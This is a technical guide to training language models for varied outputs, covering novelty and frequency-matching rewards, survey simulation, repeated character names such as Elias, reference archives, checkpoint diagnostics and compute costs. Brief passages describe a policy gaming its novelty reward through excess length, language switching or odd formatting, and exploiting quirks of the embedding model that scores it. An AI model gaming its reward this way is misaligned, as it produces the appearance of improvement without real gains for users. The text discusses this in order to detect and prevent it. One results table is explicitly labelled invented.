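The squared difference gives the weaver less than half the thief's reward, while the other three give the weaver the largest reward. The reverse KL reward is the negative logarithm of Antislop's ratio. So a designer who recomputes that ratio throughout training, and rewards what the model underuses as well as penalising what it overuses, is already training the model to match human frequencies.

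Kulkarni and colleagues chose their own targets instead of taking them from human data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target excluded two of the languages and divided the answers equally among the other three. The table gives the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from that target (lower is better).

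| Task | Squared difference | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Programming | 0.095 | 0.006 |

Forward KL did best on a simpler task, where the model had to name one item from a set of five, such as the oceans. The squared difference usually did worst. With every measure, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower after matching than after training on correctness alone.

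Small groups remove much of the benefit for rare answers. In a group of eight, a single weaver makes up 12.5% of the responses, so its forward KL reward is −0.2 instead of +9. If the group contains no weaver, there is nothing to reward. In some runs by Kulkarni and colleagues, an answer that the target called for fell below 2% of the output, even though they had first fine-tuned the model to use all five languages.

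### Simulating survey respondents

A running average across training steps gives a steadier estimate of the policy's shares. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* to train a Qwen model of the same size on American opinion surveys. The prompt describes a respondent's age, party, religion and other characteristics. For each respondent, the trainer picks one of the respondent's groups, such as Republicans, and compares the policy's answers for that group with the real ones. When the answer options have no order, the reward for an answer is the share of the group that actually gave it minus the running average of the policy's share. The policy also earns a reward for predicting the respondent's actual answer.

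The table shows results for new respondents answering the training questions. Distribution error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last column is the correlation between the model and real people in how each group departs from the overall pattern.

| Method | Correct answers | Distribution error | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shares for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
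| Supervised fit to the shares | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Reward for accuracy | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Reward for accuracy and matching | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

The first row shows a simple rule that ignores who the respondent is. The rule has the lowest distribution error because most groups differ only moderately from the whole population, but it captures none of the differences between groups. Supervised training produced nearly the same result. A designer who matches human frequencies should therefore check them separately for each group that matters.

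Adding the matching reward reduced distribution error by about a third without reducing accuracy. On new questions, the reduction was 15%. Much of the error remains, and the accuracy reward is one likely reason. If people with the same description split 60/30/10 across three answers, the two equally weighted rewards balance when the policy answers 80/20/0 instead of 60/30/10, because the accuracy reward favours the most common answer.

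### Which people, and how many

All three uses depend on whose writing the corpus contains. Project Gutenberg consists mainly of books old enough to be out of copyright, and Reddit users don't represent people in general. Even Ma and colleagues, who had real survey data, matched the survey panel without weighting it to represent the US population.

The harm from an unrepresentative corpus depends on how training uses it. Suppose a model writes "wee" for Scottish users, but the human corpus contains few Scottish writers. A distance reward would encourage the word because it looks novel, while an overuse penalty or a matching reward would discourage it. Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress dialects and minority styles, and they recommend reading the ban list before using it.

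The number of human answers also limits how closely a designer can match their distribution. With 1,000 respondents, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The error rises to 7 points with 50 respondents, the minimum that Ma and colleagues accept for a question and group, and to 17 points with eight, the number of human answers collected per prompt for NoveltyBench. Most requests for stories have no human answers.

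One way around this is to match features over many prompts instead of whole answers to one. From a general collection of human stories, the designer can measure how often heroines share a name or how often stories open with the weather, even if nobody has answered the prompt at hand. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a suitable way to pool the policy's counts over a batch. The designer still needs categories that make sense across prompts. Prism took its clusters from a set of human-written problems but spread the problems over them without matching how often people wrote each kind.

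Arabi and colleagues suggest extending their method to free text by representing the target through example responses. If s measures the similarity of two texts, the reward would be

$$r(y)=\text{mean } s(y,\text{human examples})-\text{mean } s(y,\text{groupmates})$$

up to a constant factor. Being similar to the human examples raises this reward, whereas it lowers a novelty reward measured against the same texts. Plain cosine similarity would be too crude for s, because it matches only the average vector, which very different mixtures of stories can share. They leave tests on free text to future work.

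### Model-written text in human corpora

Corpora collected since chatbots became common contain some text that models wrote. For an overuse penalty, even a little can hide a lot. If a share a of the corpus comes from models with the same habits as the policy, a true ratio of ρ appears as

$$\frac{\rho}{(1-a)+a\rho}$$

which can never exceed 1/a. With 1% model text, a phrase that the policy uses 1,000 times as often as people appears to have a ratio of 91. With 10%, the ratio appears to be 9.9. Milder overuse is less affected, since a ratio of 3.2 still appears as 3.1 with 1% model text.

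Model-written text in the human corpus harms matching in a different way, by shifting the target. If a fifth of the supposedly human metaphors come from a model whose split is 90/10/0, a true human split of 60/30/10 looks like 66/26/8, and training preserves part of the habit it was meant to remove. A distance reward is harmed least, because model clichés in the corpus count as familiar and the policy gets less reward for repeating them.

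Mislabelled data can be harder to notice than gradual contamination. Padmakumar and colleagues use TinyStories as one of their baselines for human writing, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its stories.

The simplest protection against model-written text in the corpus is to use text from before 2022, such as the 2018 release of wordfreq that Paech and colleagues cite. But an old corpus lacks names and expressions that have since become common among people, so they would look like the model's inventions and an overuse penalty would remove them. A designer can keep a list of exceptions for such words, or commission new human writing for the prompts that matter most and record how each text was produced.

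## Making the choice and checking that it worked

Suppose a developer has a story-writing model that keeps reusing names and plots. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports severe repetition in 20,000 stories that four models wrote in response to five wordings of a bare request such as "Write a story". Over half the stories featured a lighthouse, 26.5% contained the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words.

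### State the variety wanted

Plots should vary between answers to the same prompt, because a user who asks again wants a different story. Names should vary across stories from all prompts. The developer should define a metric for each kind of variation and measure both before training.

For plots, the number can be how many distinct plots appear in eight stories for one prompt. For names, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* uses the chance that two characters drawn at random from the whole collection share a name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the chance is

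$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This measure needs no list of overused names, but it hides moderate overuse, because a name given to one character in sixteen adds only 0.4 percentage points. The developer should therefore also track the share of characters with the most common name.

A developer who wants only new names may not need to train the model. In the same study, models wrote stories with placeholders for names and then proposed five sets of names. A program chose among the sets, favouring names that were rare in its records. This lowered the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4% and used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. But a milder version of the method lowered the average similarity between stories by only 0.013, so new names did little to change the rest of the stories. Our developer also wants new plots, so they train the model.

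### Choose references that can detect the repetition

For plots, it is enough to compare each story with the others in its group. The distance measure should ignore names, or the policy could earn the bonus by renaming its characters. The classifier that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues trained for NoveltyBench is suitable because they count two stories with the same plot and different names as equivalent. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, so some of the bonus will be noise.

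The developer should add another reference only if they can name the gap it would fill. Here the gap is that names repeat across prompts, because a group bonus still allows one Elias in every group. A single record of names, shared across all prompts, fills that gap. The complaint isn't about similarity to old stories as such, so the developer doesn't need a fixed reference set.

A record that starts empty can't reveal overuse at first, and a fixed list of favourites misses whatever replaces them. When *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance of a collision between other names rose to 1.4%, the highest of the eight strategies it compared. Google's Gemma, for example, switched to Hemlock. The ban also led models to use more invented names, and the share of English names that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. The study's own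 method scores each name by its frequency in the original model's stories or in the current run, whichever is higher.

In training, one record can do both jobs. It starts with the original model's name frequencies, and those fade as new stories come in.

### Write the reward and set the forgetting

A reward for one story could then be

$$r = Q + g\lambda D - \mu N$$

Q is the story's quality from 0 to 1, and D is the share of other stories in its group that have a different plot. N is the recorded share of the most overused name in the story. The factor g is 1 if the story passes a quality threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The name penalty applies to every story, so the policy can't avoid it by writing badly.

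*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each prompt. It scores five answers from the untrained model, then takes the lowest score and adds a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the mean. If the scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.66) = 0.62. This avoids using one threshold that may be too low for nearly every prompt, as Diversified GRPO's probably was.

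With λ = 0.3, a story with a unique plot gets a bonus of 0.3. If the other seven stories in its group all share another plot, each gets about 0.04, only because it differs from the unique story. These small bonuses raise the group's average reward, which GRPO subtracts from every story's reward, so the unique story gains less. To compensate in groups of eight, the developer raises λ by a factor of 7/3, to 0.7. The correction is approximate because stories below the threshold get no bonus.

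Apart from the name penalty, a story below the threshold can never score higher than one above it. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) suggests that this ordering matters. In its training on mathematics, each answer gets a base reward of 0.5 if it matches the majority and −1 if it doesn't, plus a novelty bonus. The two groups' reward ranges meet at a novelty weight of 1.5, and performance fell when large weights made them overlap.

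The name record needs a rate of forgetting. If sₙ is the recorded share of name n and bₙ is its share in the latest batch, the update after each step could be

$$s_n \leftarrow 0.966\,s_n + 0.034\,b_n$$

An old entry then loses half its weight in 20 steps. With μ = 2, a story's penalty is 0.2 for a name with a 10% share and 0.01 for a name with a 0.5% share.

### Test on a small run

A run of 100 steps covers five half-lives, long enough to show whether old names return as they fade from the record. The developer should train four versions: quality alone, quality with the plot bonus, quality with the name penalty, and all three together. Each needs about three runs with different random seeds, because variety can collapse early in one run and late in another.

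Before any of this, the developer can replay saved stories through the name record, in the order the model wrote them, to see how large the name penalty would be and whether it would stay that size. Yardımcı used such a replay to find out whether a robot's novelty reward would fade.

### How a mathematics model differs

For a model that should find varied correct solutions, the quality threshold is matching the answer key. The natural reference is again the group of solutions sampled for the same problem, but the comparison has to be between methods, since all correct solutions to a problem share a final answer. A record shared across prompts would do harm by penalizing the model for reusing a good method on many problems, which is fine. A separate archive for each problem helps only if training returns to the same problems.

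Only correct solutions should earn the novelty bonus. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also cap it, because on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than correctness. The effect of the distance measure may show only when the model gets several attempts. In Hu, Jia and colleagues' experiments, embeddings beat word sequences by five points on pass@16 but by only one point on pass@1.

Researchers often use pass@k to track lost variety, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* notes. A policy that solves every problem by one method still has a perfect pass@k, so the developer should also count the different methods among correct solutions.

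### What to log at each checkpoint

In the story example, the developer sets aside 100 prompts and samples eight stories for each at every checkpoint. Both numbers must stay the same because the count of distinct plots depends on how many stories are sampled.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Average score, and share of stories below the threshold | Variety gained by writing worse stories |
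| Distance within groups | Distinct plots among eight stories for one prompt | The same plot again and again |
| Distance across prompts | Chance that two characters share a name, and share of the top name | Habits that appear whatever the prompt |
| Distance from earlier checkpoints | Comparison with saved stories for the same prompts | Drift, or a return to old stories |
| Distance from a fixed set | Distance to the nearest of 64 original stories for the same prompt | How far training has moved the model |

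Average distance is a poor substitute for counting plots because it can be higher for two plots than for eight. If eight stories use two plots, four stories each, and the plots are 1 apart, the average distance between two stories is 16/28, or 0.57. If the eight stories use eight different plots, each 0.5 from the others, the average is only 0.50.

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit. When they rewarded the average distance between answers, two cities dominated the model's 100 answers. They got more cities by rewarding the volume that the answers' embedding vectors span, which is close to zero when the answers form a few tight clusters.

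### Measuring distance from earlier outputs

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, train one model both to write programming problems and to solve them. They track how far each new batch lies from a buffer of all earlier problems:

$$D_{\text{buffer}}=\frac{1}{|B|\,|M|}\sum_{x\in B}\sum_{x'\in M}\big(1-\text{sim}(x,x')\big)$$

B is the new batch, M is the buffer, and sim is the similarity of two problems. Jana and colleagues read a high value as a sign that the model is still reaching new kinds of problems, and a falling value as a sign that it is reusing old ones.

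They also reject any problem whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.95. Without this filter, new problems moved closer to the buffer during training, at different times in the three runs. Runs that stayed varied for longer did better on a coding benchmark. The average pass@20 was similar with and without the filter (33.7% and 33.0%), but the standard deviation between runs was 0.28 points with it and 1.5 without.

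A steady value can be misleading, though. Suppose the buffer holds two kinds of problem in equal numbers, at distance 1 from each other. A batch with only one kind scores 0.5, and so does a batch with half of each. For embeddings of length one, we can separate these cases by also computing the average distance within the batch and within the buffer, counting each text's zero distance to itself. Then

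$$2D_{\text{buffer}}-D_{\text{within }B}-D_{\text{within }M}=\lVert \bar b-\bar m\rVert^2$$

where b̄ and m̄ are the average vectors of the batch and the buffer. This shift is 0.5 for the batch with one kind of problem and 0 for the mixed batch. It can still miss changes that leave the average vector in place.

A shift near zero can be good or bad, depending on the task. For a model that writes practice problems, as in *R-Diverse*, it may mean that the problems have stopped changing. For a story model that already produces many plots per prompt, it may mean that the model has settled on a good mixture of plots.

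### Failure signatures

| Pattern | What the log shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied groups with the same names everywhere | Many plots per prompt, but characters often share names across prompts | The reward compares names only within groups, or not at all | Add a name record shared by all prompts |
| Identical batches that change over time | One plot per prompt at each checkpoint, with large shifts between checkpoints | An archive reward with a weak group term or none | Add or strengthen the group term |
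| Large deviation with little spread | Stories far from the fixed set, but few plots per prompt | Distance from the fixed set outweighs variety in the group | Cap or reduce the reward for deviation |
| Rising novelty with falling quality | Distances rise while quality falls, often with changes in length or format | The bonus is too large or the quality threshold too low | Raise the threshold and cap the bonus |
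| A bonus that fades | The archive bonus falls while the other distances hold steady | The archive has grown | Cap the archive or rescale its distances |

To confirm that the novelty bonus is fading, the developer can score the same saved stories against an early copy of the archive and a late one. If the stories score lower against the late copy, the decline comes from the archive, not from a change in the policy.

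When novelty rises and quality falls, reading the stories often shows that the model is exploiting the novelty measure. *Forty Shades of Blue* subtracts reward for excessive length, language switching and odd formatting, all of which can raise measured distance without giving the user anything new.

### Diagnosing an invented run

The numbers below are invented. In this run, the developer used the plot bonus but penalised only the 20 names the original model used most often. The shift measures how much each checkpoint's stories differ from those of all earlier checkpoints, with names removed.

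| Step | Quality | Plots in 8 stories | Chance of a shared name | Part from new names | Shift | Distance from original stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 2.6 | 7.0% | 0.3% | – | 0.07 |
| 50 | 83 | 3.9 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 83 | 4.6 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 82 | 4.7 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The plot bonus nearly doubled the number of plots without lowering quality. The final shift was small, so there is no sign that the policy is cycling through plots. Distance from the original stories starts at 0.07 because even a new story from the untrained model differs a little from its nearest neighbour. Only the rise above 0.07 counts as movement.

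The fixed list didn't work for names. Collisions fell at first and then came back, and by step 150 they all involved names that weren't on the list. If one name causes nearly all of them, its share is about the square root of 0.058, or 24% of all characters, and counting the names would identify it. A larger plot bonus wouldn't help, because the classifier ignores names, and more training would probably make the problem worse. The developer should replace the fixed list with the running record.

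### Evaluate with other references and another embedding model

A policy can learn to exploit the quirks of whatever scores it in training. If the evaluation uses the same eight stored stories and the same embedding model, the policy will score well there by exploiting the same quirks.

Albalak and colleagues changed almost everything between training and evaluation of creative priming. They measured the distance to the nearest of 64 stored responses instead of the mean distance over eight, because an average can mask a near-copy. They used an embedding model from a different company to avoid overfitting to one model, and replaced the reward model with a separate judge.

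They then counted only responses that passed thresholds for both quality and deviation, and repeated the count over the full range of thresholds so that the ranking didn't depend on one choice of thresholds. They compared the spread of the remaining responses using the effective number of distinct responses rather than the average distance between them. Average distance would favour a method with only two surviving responses, because two texts can easily be far apart, while a larger set scores as high only if all its pairs are equally far apart.

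Two embedding models can still share a weakness, such as sensitivity to length. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) describes a more independent check for plots. GPT-5 reduces each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compares those summaries. This method agreed with human judges 82% of the time on which of two stories was closer to a third, while the judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

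The method can also be used to compare models with people. For most of the ten models, a story was closer to another story by the same model than to one from a different source 80–90% of the time. A human story was closer to another human's story only 31% of the time. A developer could test whether training lowers the model's percentage.

### What each reference set costs

The table assumes 20,000 prompts, steps of 256 prompts with eight answers each, and embeddings that take up two kilobytes.

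| Reference set | Storage | Comparisons per step | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the group | None | 7,168 | None |
| Archive, six answers per prompt | 250 MB | 12,288 | None |
| Archive, all answers from the last 100 steps | 420 MB | 419 million | None |
| Archive, counts of names or clusters | Under 1 MB | One lookup per name or answer | None |
| Eight early answers per prompt | 330 MB | 16,384 | 160,000 answers |
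| Eight answers per prompt from other models | 330 MB | 16,384 | 160,000 answers, at the provider's price |
| Human text, as a list of frequencies | A few megabytes | One lookup per word or phrase | A sample of model text to compare |
| Human text, as a searchable corpus | Up to 20 TB | 204,800, after a fast search | None |

Even 419 million comparisons take a modern graphics processor only a moment. Embedding the answers usually takes longer, and every reward based on embeddings requires it. *BR-NS* (Coninx, 2021) argues that novelty search must limit its archive because the computation needed to find nearest neighbours grows slightly faster than the archive. For language models, generating answers takes so much computation that the fading bonus is a better reason to limit the archive. The archive can also be too small. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022)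 found that a large archive corrected a bias in where the search explored, by letting it go back past its starting point.

Using an archive as a filter takes much more compute than using it as part of a reward, because the model has to replace every answer the filter rejects. Jana and colleagues had enough compute for about 50 training steps with their filter, compared with about 200 without it.

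The checks take little compute. Ten checkpoints with 800 stories each come to 8,000 stories, about as many as four training steps produce. By contrast, choosing names with a program after the model has written the story requires no training, but it more than triples the number of tokens for every story the model writes.
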